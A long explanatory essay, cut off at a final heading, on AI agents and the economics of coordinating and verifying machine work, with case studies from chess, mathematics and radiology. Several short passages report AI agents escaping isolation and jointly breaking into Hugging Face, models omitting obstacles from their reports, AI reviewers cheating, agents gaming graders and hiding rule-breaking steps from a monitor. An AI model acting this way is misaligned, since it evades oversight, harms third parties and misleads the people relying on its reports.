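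One example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, writers have the reverse, and coordinators have 1 in both. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding skill and average writing skill, so a low average in either one reduces it sharply. A coder alone scores 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills and scores 5. Infobae describes a test on 100 people that supports the idea that complementary skills help, in which pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

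Larger firms can divide up work more finely, but they lose more information between colleagues. If c is the members' average coordination, output per person peaks at a size of

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

Specialists have a coordination value of 0.75, so their best team has six members. Coordinators have a value of 0.97, and adding one raises the best team size to seven. Once this value exceeds 1, a bigger firm is always more productive. A coordinator would earn 0.70 alone but earns 2.41 in a firm because she makes everyone else more productive.

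The model then adds AI that firms can copy at a compute cost of 1 per copy. A person who doesn't work for a firm gets 0.25.

| | AI task skill | AI coordination | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay | Coordinators employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 2 |
| Superhuman task skill | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Coordination above 1 | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | about 1 |
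| Both | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0 |

Minimal AGI matches the average person assessed individually, but teams of people with complementary skills still outperform it, and all fourteen workers keep their jobs. Their pay still falls because firms can add copies of the AGI until the price of the firms' output drops from 0.30 to 0.20.

When AI has superhuman task skills but still coordinates poorly, human coordinators earn more than human specialists. The coordinators work in firms made up almost entirely of AI, while the specialists serve a smaller market. Of the 0.48 a coordinator earns, about 0.08 pays for her own task skills, which are a twelfth of an AI copy's, and the rest pays for her coordinating better than the AI does.

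This is a gain in relative pay only, since a coordinator's pay has fallen from 2.41 before AI to 0.48, a fifth as much. The price of the firms' output has fallen to about 0.03, so she can buy twice as much of it as before, but far less of anything whose price hasn't fallen.

Coordinators become redundant once AI coordinates well too. When AI's coordination skill is above 1, a single giant AI firm takes over the large market, and about one of the two coordinators loses her job. Both lose their jobs when AI also has superhuman task skills. All twelve specialists still have work in the smaller market, but they earn 0.27, barely more than they would outside it. Imas and colleagues note that regulation, competition and limits on capacity would probably prevent such a giant firm in practice.

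In this example, a coordinator's pay never rises as AI improves. In another of the paper's simulations, it rises at first, because AI that coordinates better makes firms larger, and good human coordination is worth more in a large firm. Pay falls only as the AI improves further. Directing more agents doesn't guarantee higher pay either. In a third simulation, each coordinator ends up directing about 78 AI copies but earns only 0.6% more than she could outside the firm.

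Current agents are well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. They also cite an estimate implying that doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40% to 60%, though it ignores the value of finishing sooner. The evidence on firms is less encouraging for would-be managers, since startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than their peers, and both managers and entry-level workers make up a smaller share of their staff.

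### Why jobs can disappear gradually or all at once

Two further simulations in *Organizing Intelligence* show how people lose their jobs. Both raise what a person can get outside a firm to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy.

In one case, specialists and AI work in the same firm. As the AI's task skill rises from 3 to about 3.3, the number of specialists falls smoothly from 4.6 to zero. Mixed firms make sense when people and machines have different strengths. A slightly better machine is then worth replacing a few people with, while those who remain still supply something the firm is short of.

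In the other, the specialists end up in teams of their own, competing with firms that employ only AI. The AI's task skill stays at 4 while its coordination improves. At first the specialists keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, which falls from 1.14 to 1, the least they will accept because they could earn that elsewhere. When the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, AI firms can undercut the specialists' teams even at that wage, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

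Job losses can also go from gradual to sudden as AI coordinates better, so a slow decline in employment won't necessarily stay slow. Pay may be the better warning sign. In a note on the paper, Imas writes that AI's impact will probably show up in wages before employment or market structure. But pay gives less warning in the model of workers and solvers, where the best overseer's pay doesn't fall until the agents can work without her.

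### Coordinating machines and checking them

In both models, people have a reason to move into supervision, at least for a time. Supervising pays well while agents are cheap and numerous but still get stuck or work badly together, and one more improvement in the agents can end that.

But a supervisor in these models isn't necessarily a safeguard. Coordinating machines means dividing work among them, passing on the information each one needs and resolving conflicts between their plans, but not checking what they produce. An accountant could get a hundred agents to deliver every set of accounts on time without noticing that one had invented an entry.

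Coordinating and checking also limit team size in different ways. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models a firm where AI takes over the routine part of managing people. If each team member takes 5% of a manager's time, she can manage 20. If AI does everything except the decisions that need her, and those take 1% of her time per member, she can manage 100. If no such decisions remain, there is no limit. Farach assumes how much time these decisions take rather than measuring it, and cautions that managing agents may be different. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) separates the number of agents needed to organise other agents from the number a person can reliably oversee. The second number depends on how tired the person gets and how many missed errors are acceptable.

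In *Organizing Intelligence*, misaligned goals matter only because they make large firms less productive. This leaves out the harm that well-coordinated agents can do, which an incident cited in the paper illustrates. During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues present this as a breakdown that can happen when groups of agents grow without tight control. But the agents coordinated well enough to carry out an attack together, so better coordination wouldn't have made them safer. The copies in the paper's model could likewise work together perfectly and all make the same mistake.

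The model of workers and solvers assumes that an agent that fails knows it has failed and asks for help, so it leaves out hidden errors. Suppose instead that an agent's failures look like its successes. A person who knows everything would then have to check every job. If a check takes as long as answering a question, she could oversee only two agents instead of 13. With agents at 0.85, she would add 0.15 to the output of each and earn 0.30 in total, less than the 1.00 she could earn by working alone, so nobody would take the job. But the model treats a wrong set of accounts as merely worthless, when it could cost the client far more than having no accounts. Checking would be worthwhile if that loss were large enough and the client were willing to pay to avoid it.

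## Why checking machine work may become the scarce job

When an agent's failures look like its successes, a client will pay someone to search for the failures only if they cost more than the search. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a model of the whole economy around this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that once machines can do most tasks cheaply, growth depends on how much of the machines' work people can verify. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, machines can do the checking too.

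### Two costs that fall at different speeds

For each task, the model compares the cost of having a machine do it with the cost of having a person verify the result. In the simplest version,

cost to automate = i / K

where i ranks tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest, and K is compute multiplied by the knowledge that machines can use. If K doubles, every task costs half as much to automate. Firms use an agent once this cost is below a person's wage, w. The other cost is

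cost to verify = w × t / S

where t is the time it takes for the truth about a result to come out, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code contains certain errors, while an investor in start-ups may wait years to learn whether a company was a good bet. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, even if the checking itself takes an hour, because the checker is liable for the result until then. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often foresee how a case will turn out. Firms have a budget, B, for verifying a task, and if verification costs more than that, they can't afford it.

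K can grow as fast as firms build data centres and improve algorithms, but S grows only as fast as people learn, and it may shrink if agents take over the routine work on which juniors train. Hiring more experienced people doesn't necessarily make verification cheaper. If a novice charges $50 an hour and it takes an hour to find out whether the work is right, verification costs $50. An expert with four times the experience would need a quarter of the time, but if she charges $300 an hour, verification costs $75.

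### Four zones of work

The two costs divide all tasks into four zones, shown here with an everyday example of each.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: matching a ledger to a bank statement | Runaway risk zone: advice on saving for retirement |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: choosing the trainee who will make the best partner in 15 years |

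Anyone can check whether a ledger matches the bank's figures or whether a pipe still leaks, but some work takes longer to check than to do. An agent can write a retirement plan in seconds, and the client may need 30 years to find out whether it was a good one.

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. The verifiable share consists of the tasks that meet both conditions, and the runaway risk zone consists of those that are cheap to automate but too costly to verify. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 60 are cheap to automate, 50 are affordable to verify and 35 are both. The gap is 10 points, but the runaway risk zone contains 25 tasks. The two figures differ because 15 of the tasks that people can afford to verify are still too costly to automate.

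Now suppose more compute makes 90 tasks cheap to automate, including 45 of the 50 that people can verify. The gap widens to 40 points and the risk zone grows to 45 tasks. The verifiable share also rises, from 35% to 45%, but more compute can't raise it above 50%.

### What the model derives and what it assumes

That ceiling is the model's central result. As compute grows without limit, machines can do every task cheaply, but the verifiable share of tasks never exceeds the share that people can afford to check. More experience, faster feedback or a larger budget raises the ceiling. These results follow almost directly from the model's definitions.

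The model also treats alignment, meaning how closely agents pursue what people want, as something that decays without maintenance. If the gap is positive and stays constant, alignment settles at

T / (T + η × gap)

where T is the share of people's time that goes into steering and checking, and η is how readily agents drift. With a gap of 0.4 and η equal to 1, alignment settles at 0.2 if people spend a tenth of their time on oversight and at 0.56 if they spend half. These values are only illustrative. The paper is theoretical, and its authors don't estimate η or either cost curve from data.

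The model's conclusion depends largely on its production function, which counts agents' output only if it is verifiable. A correct set of accounts that is impractical to check therefore adds nothing in the model, even though the client can still use it. If most unchecked work is good enough, checking limits growth less than the model implies.

The model also does not show that checkers will be well paid, because Catalini and colleagues take the wage as given, along with the checking budget and the growth of compute. They expect high earnings for experts who can verify and insure machines' work, but they only sketch that argument, outside the model. In the runaway risk zone, checking is scarce but nobody buys it, because it costs more than firms will spend. The harm this does to other people is a separate question from whether it creates jobs.

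Catalini and colleagues define human verification to exclude whatever machines learn to check. Once a programmer can replace her review with an automatic test, they count that check as execution. This definition keeps some verification human but doesn't specify how much.

### Smith's version: keeping AI on task

Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion on Noahpinion without a formal model. He compares the overseer of the future to the boss in the film *Office Space*, who pesters his engineers for pointless reports but, in his clumsy way, keeps clever people working on what the company wants. Smith expects human work to shift over the next few years from technical tasks to verifying AI's output. He thinks that in perhaps 10 or 20 years, people's main productive role will be to keep autonomous systems on task. He also predicts that middle managers' salaries will rise relative to those of the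 juniors whose output AI makes cheap.

He expects this work to grow because people will give agents longer and vaguer assignments. A simple agent asked for a video game will just make one, but a far more capable agent might first run large experiments on people to gather material. Agents also do in minutes what takes a person hours, so one that manages somebody's affairs for months does an enormous amount of work between human decisions. Small departures from what the person wanted can add up over that time.

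Smith's best evidence is an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found a massive increase in made-up references even though AI models have invented facts much less often since 2024. People are producing so much more text that even a lower error rate yields more errors. But the same example counts against his forecast of a hiring boom. References are easy to check, and the made-up ones got through because academic publishing isn't set up to check them. More errors will create jobs only if someone finds it worthwhile to pay for catching them.

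### What one check is worth

A firm can work out the most it should pay for a check:

value of a check = chance of an error × share of errors caught × loss from an error

Suppose 10% of the accounts an AI agent prepares contain an error that would cost the client $500. If an accountant catches 80% of these errors, each check is worth $40 on average. If the error rate falls to 1%, a check is worth $4, and an error would have to cost $5,000 for it to be worth $40 again. False alarms reduce the value further, because someone has to spend time on them.

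Suppose an accountant takes 20 minutes to check a machine's work, which costs $15 at $45 an hour. If each error would cost $500 and the check catches every error, it pays for itself only when the error rate is above 3%.

More volume alone doesn't change that. A thousand sets of accounts with a 10% error rate contain 100 errors, and so do 10,000 sets with a 1% error rate. But in the larger batch, a check costs $15 and is worth only $4, so the firm won't buy any. Volume helps if the accountant knows where to look. If a screening program flags a tenth of the 10,000 sets, and those include 80 of the 100 errors, then 8% of the flagged sets are wrong and checking one is worth $32. The firm would buy 1,000 checks, as many as before. Demand for overseers therefore grows only if stakes and volume together rise faster than the error rate falls, and volume counts only to the extent that the firm can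 target its checks.

For now, machines make errors fairly often. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI's Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts. That implies an average error rate per attempt of between 9% and 37.5%, so the 10% in the example is near the low end.

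The share of errors that a person catches also depends on what the machine reports. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If an agent tells an accountant that it couldn't reconcile three bank accounts, she knows where to start. If it leaves that out, she may need to search everything, which costs more and catches fewer errors.

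Stakes will probably rise as firms hand machines larger jobs, such as the analysis behind a company purchase instead of a single invoice. But the stakes won't necessarily rise as fast as errors fall, and an accountant whose clients are all small shops can't count on that increase.

### When a machine does the checking

The main objection to oversight as a career is that machines will do the checking too, and cheaply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Astra's price as $8 per million tokens (units of text) read and $40 per million written. At those prices, reading 20,000 tokens of accounts and writing 5,000 tokens of comments costs 36 cents. Even with a 1% error rate, a machine that caught only half of the errors would save $2.50 per set of accounts.

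A sensible firm will therefore run the machine check first and pay a person only to find what it misses. In the example with a 10% error rate, suppose the machine catches 60% of the errors. The error rate falls to 4%, and a check by an accountant who catches 80% of the remaining errors is worth $16 instead of $40, barely more than the $15 it costs.

Some checking in mathematics already takes very little effort. Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, no matter who wrote it or how. Catalini and colleagues count mathematical proofs among the AI results that people can safely use without knowing how the machine found them, because checking a proof takes much less effort than fully understanding it. People can trust the proof without following the argument, though someone still has to confirm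 that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

Accounting has a much weaker equivalent, the rule that debits must equal credits. An agent that invents an entry to make a ledger balance passes this check, because the rule doesn't compare the ledger with what the company did. Proof checkers are powerful because the formal statement contains everything that has to be true. Few clients could formally write down everything they want from their accounts.

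### Blind spots that machines share

Where no mechanical test exists, firms can have one AI model review another's work. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 sets of accounts contain errors and a reviewer catches 90 of them. A second, equally skilled reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would catch nine of the remaining ten. Copies of the first reviewer would tend to miss the same ten, no matter how many the firm used.

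Catalini and colleagues build this concern into their model. AI reviewers make verification look cheap, so the measured verifiable share rises. But the reviewers' shared blind spots make agents drift faster from what people want. The model assumes that this penalty is far above 1, which the paper does not measure. If it were close to 1, more compute would lower the cost of reliable checking as well as execution, and the human bottleneck could disappear.

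Some evidence suggests that AI models share blind spots. In an experiment that Smith cites, models that screened job applicants preferred résumés they had written themselves, even when the content was equally good. This bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models, and the researchers found ways to cut it by about half. Smith also cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who found that the AIs he used to review other AIs' work often cheated or cut corners themselves.

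An AI agent can also tailor its work to a machine reviewer. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. That is one blogger's impression, but it illustrates why an AI grader's high marks can become less informative as agents get better at earning them.

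Other evidence is more favourable to machine reviewers. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team from Princeton and the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. AI reviewers had already spotted many of the same problems, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. In this case, the machines were worse at acting on criticism than at producing it. The experiment covers only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that a machine had written them.

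### Research with a score

The companies that build AI systems expect to use AI to check whether those systems are safe. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, they fear that human researchers won't keep up once AI helps to improve itself. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, hopes to build a model that is as good as people at this research and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

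Machines can already do part of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, such as deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them, received scores on several public tests and tried again. The researchers also kept one test hidden from the agents, to discourage methods that only raised the public scores. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours and also worked on larger models.

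For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. But being able to make that many attempts is also an economic advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so a full run of five agents cost at most about $960 in model fees. That is less than the cost of eight hours of one researcher's time at $150 an hour.

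The study also used the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, for both the agents and the monitor that had to approve their code. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, but nobody knows how much went undetected. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

People still chose which failures to study and which tests to use. The choice of tests mattered because when agents could optimise for only one, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The study suggests that people could decide what counts as success while machines search for ways to achieve it. That work is important, but it may not employ many people, since one set of tests can guide thousands of attempts.

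Machines can also show good judgement about which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert on each task with less than half the computing for experiments and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The computing advantage is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times. Still, this result makes it hard to argue that research judgement in general is beyond machines.

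### Research without a score

Machines do much worse when they get no feedback on whether they were right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, can tell which one experts would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. Almost all the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

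Being good at other work didn't seem to help. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points in either direction, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Some failures look fixable. Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, which the researchers had been told to ignore. On pairs that came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

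The human experts weren't reliable judges at first either. Baig and colleagues found that the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement reached 68% only after both discussion and a filter for strong confidence. The 77% applies to the pairs with the clearest differences. The experts also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The test measures agreement with experts, not the ability to tell which research would succeed.

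### Which checks stay human longest

The speed of feedback explains much of the contrast between these results, as the model of Catalini and colleagues would suggest. When the right answer is known quickly, machines can learn from it and firms can measure how well the machines do. In accounting, machines should therefore take over matching ledgers to bank statements first, then questions that written rules can settle. They will take longer to learn to judge an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay their debts, or whether a restructuring serves the owners' goals.

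Human checkers help speed this up. Machines can learn what an expert would have noticed from the checkers' corrections, code reviews and audit logs, so an accountant who oversees AI agents may be producing the training data for her replacement.

Slow feedback also makes it hard for people to become good at checking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in alignment research, people and agents could miss the same systematic errors and become falsely confident that a system is safe. A client who can't tell whether the agent was right can't easily tell whether the overseer was right either, so she may not want to pay much for the overseer's opinion unless the possible loss is very large or a law requires it.

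Smith would reply that people will always know best what they want. But an agent can ask the client directly, so this is no reason for the client to hire an overseer. A paid overseer has to know what somebody else wants, and a machine with a complete record of the client's past decisions could compete with her at that. Smith accepts that an AI might one day predict people's wishes better than they can, but he expects such an AI to have its own goals, so someone would still need to keep it under control.

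Human oversight can last as a safeguard only if people keep catching errors that machine reviewers miss, though they needn't be better reviewers overall. In the example with a 10% error rate and a loss of $500, suppose machines catch 60% of the errors. An accountant who catches only 25% of all errors still saves $12.50 per set of accounts on average if those are all errors the machines miss, while one who catches the same 60% as the machines saves nothing more.

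## What people do in fields where machines already win

Chess has the longest record of people trying to add something to a machine that already outplays them. The records in mathematics, radiology and software are much shorter, but the stakes in those fields are higher.

### The rise and fall of human-engine chess teams

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. The last major match between a person and a program took place in 2006, and the program won. By then Kasparov had proposed that people play alongside programs instead of against them. From 2005 to 2008 a sponsor in Abu Dhabi paid for eight "freestyle" tournaments, in which players could use any software and any helpers. People called the teams of humans and programs centaurs. A pair of amateurs who knew their software well won the first event.

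The person on a human-engine chess team rarely calculated better than the engine. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person's main job was to decide which program to trust when two disagreed. Nickel's *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists other tasks, such as dividing the time, choosing which lines to analyze more deeply and exploiting an opposing engine's known weaknesses.

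It is less certain than people often assume that centaurs, teams of humans and chess engines, played better than engines alone. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of simulated teams, describes the centaurs of those years as better than the best people and the best machines alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical analysis from the University at Buffalo, found more mixed results. It compares 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers playing alone in the same period, using a 2013 engine to evaluate the moves. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched that engine's choice, but slightly fewer than half for how little their errors worsened their positions.

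Nickel gives more direct figures for a 2014 tournament with 30 entrants. In the first 18 of its 29 rounds, human-led teams played 96 games against engines running alone. A draw counts as half a point.

| Games played by human-led teams | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games against engines | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |
| With White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| With Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
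| Against the engine Cryptic | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |

The teams played White, which moves first, more often than Black. With an equal split, they would have scored about 54%. Nickel attributes most of their advantage to the opening, where they could prepare in advance. Against Cryptic, a private engine on unusually strong hardware, they only broke even.

A human-led team called Intagrand still won the 2014 Freestyle Battle, with 20.5 points from 29 games (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). In a 2017 freestyle tournament with the same $20,000 in prizes, an engine came first and the best human-led team came third. Human-led teams therefore probably lost their edge over engines between the two events, though a single tournament can't date the change precisely. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), says that human-machine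 teams were useful for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. He thinks this period would have been even shorter if organisers had kept running the tournaments that could have exposed its end.

Correspondence chess ought to give people their best chance, since they have days to think about each move and the international rules allow engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had 12 more wins than losses. In one game, Edwards spent dozens of moves coaxing his opponent into advancing a pawn. He thinks people can still see further than engines into this kind of long-term plan. He then found that the next step would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which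 the rules don't allow, so the game was drawn.

Strong correspondence chess events now regularly end without a single win, so a player who oversees the machine better than their opponents can gain very little from it. The draws don't prove that the people contribute nothing, because two perfect players might also draw every game.

The best chess players were also not necessarily the best at working with engines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments and tournaments where people only selected and tuned the engines. In the tournaments with engines, chess skill no longer explained who won. People still differed in how well they used the engines, but this ability was unrelated or even negatively related to how well they played chess. An accountant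 who is excellent at closing books may therefore not be as good at supervising agents that close them, although, unlike a chess player, she has clients whose business she needs to understand.

Software has since taken over the job of choosing which program to use. Marginal Revolution cites work in which researchers combined up to ten differently trained systems. The combined system switched to another approach when one got stuck, and it played better than DeepMind's AlphaZero did alone.

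*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of 84 groups of chess studies, points out that people getting better results with a machine doesn't establish that the team is better than the machine. A beginner with an engine can beat a grandmaster and still play worse than the engine would alone. The same holds for oversight in any job. An experiment that compares an accountant using AI with an accountant working alone doesn't show whether an employer should keep the accountant. The employer needs to compare the pair with the AI alone, and to repeat the comparison as the AI improves, because help that was once useful can become neutral or harmful, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns.

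### Paying for a person

People never stopped paying to watch humans play chess. The New Atlantis noted that stronger chess engines were competing online while Magnus Carlsen defended his world title in London in 2018, but most of the chess world was watching Carlsen. His match had a prize fund of €1 million, about 50 times the value of the freestyle prizes.

Prospect's *Escaping checkmate* describes how organisers protect chess contests by banning electronic devices. Professional players therefore compete only with each other. They use engines to prepare, but sponsors and audiences pay them to play without engines.

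Alex Imas, who co-wrote the earlier model of coordination in firms, thinks the value of much work in rich economies will also depend partly on a person doing it. In *What will be scarce?*, he calls such work the relational sector and includes nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and live performance.

His argument starts from what people do with the money that automation saves them. Suppose a household spends $45,000 a year on goods that machines can make and $15,000 on services it wants from people. If automation cuts the price of the goods by 80%, they cost $9,000 and the household saves $36,000. If it spends half of that on services from people, those services rise from 25% to 55% of its budget. But the household must still have $60,000 to spend, and it may not if its wages came from making the goods.

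Farming is the main precedent. It employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, although the country produces far more food. Imas cites a study that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to people getting richer and wanting different things, and the rest to changes in relative prices. He also has experimental evidence that people value exclusivity, but less so when AI made the work. Bidders valued a human-made art print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated one only 21% more.

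Bars still pay bands, including terrible ones, a century after the player piano was invented and even though better recordings are available, according to *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* from the American think tank EIG.

Imas expects jobs monitoring AI systems to be "transitional", while Noah Smith forecasts the opposite. Smith replies that he has seen people pay extra for a driverless Waymo taxi to avoid sharing the car with a human driver. In a column that Asia Times reprinted, he adds that children who grow up with AI tutors and companions may care less about the human touch than their parents do.

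The economist Philip Trammell raised a more serious objection in the comments on Imas's essay. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero. Trammell thinks this is because inventors kept creating new things to buy. AI will speed that up, so what billionaires buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are as rich.

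The claim in Imas's essay is narrower than the one Trammell disputes. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies. Nearly 50 million Americans already work in what he counts as its main categories. Chess is a poor model for most of those jobs, because millions of people can watch one match, so their money supports only a few players. A nurse can care for only a few patients at a time, so care will provide many more jobs than chess, but each nurse's pay has to come from far fewer people.

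### Mathematics after the proofs became cheap

In mathematics, machines overtook people on famous open problems within months. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July the AI model Fable had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture. In November OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation.

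The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to move each point in space to another point. One can calculate a determinant from the derivatives of these formulas. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then other polynomial formulas can undo the map. No formula can undo a map that sends two different points to the same place, because it couldn't return that place to both. One can therefore verify a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two such points.

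Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Verifying it establishes that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions, but doesn't explain why such a counterexample exists, how anyone could have thought of it or which other conjectures are now in doubt. The "digestion" in Tao's title is the work of answering those questions. Explanation makes up an even larger part of the remaining human work when a result has already been verified by the proof checker Lean.

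The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, thinks researchers can no longer treat a proof as evidence that its author understood the problem. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), it says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November.

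The committee lets both authors and reviewers use AI. But each author may submit at most five papers, and every submission must be public, carry its authors' names and include a video in which an author explains the work. Recording the video takes much longer for someone who has to learn the paper first than for someone who already understands it, who needs little time. A video is weaker evidence of understanding than an interview, because an author can read out a machine-written explanation.

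*How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes advice from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Mathematicians and computer scientists could still compete for jobs under this advice, but a long list of theorems would count for less.

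Neither reform settles who should pay for understanding. Universities and governments fund most pure mathematics, largely through the salaries of people who also teach. They have been buying proofs and understanding together, and while only people could prove theorems, they never had to price the two separately. A company that wants a faster algorithm may pay for one that works without caring why it works. A published explanation benefits all its readers, whether or not they paid for it, so private buyers will tend to fund too few explanations.

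Students are the most obvious remaining customers, because they pay to understand mathematics themselves. But machines can explain proofs too, and universities may decide they need fewer professors. Testing candidates' understanding helps a university choose whom to hire, but it does not create more posts.

### Radiology, where a person still reads the scan

It is less clear that machines have won in radiology. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The women were randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported breast cancer screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI scored the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. High-risk mammograms then usually went to two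 radiologists, and the rest to one.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the group with AI support and 73.8% in the other group, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those the screening missed, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. If two people each read 1,000 mammograms, they do 2,000 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 1,120. Of these, 1,000 are the single human reading that every mammogram still gets. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how much that human reading adds. It compares people who have AI with people who don't, the same comparison that proved misleading in chess.

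AI hasn't reduced the demand for radiologists. Deena Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Reading images is only part of the job, and the number of scans can grow when each one takes less time to read.

Law keeps people in the job as well. The US Mammography Quality Standards Act requires a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read it, so they can't make the Swedish saving unless the law changes. Liability also keeps physicians involved. Mousa describes malpractice policies that cover only diagnoses a licensed physician has reviewed, so a hospital that let software decide alone would have to pay for the software's mistakes itself.

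Patients, insurers and governments therefore pay for a human reading whether or not it improves the diagnosis. If regulators let AI clear low-risk mammograms by itself, most of those 1,000 single readings could disappear, even if the software didn't improve.

### Software and AI research

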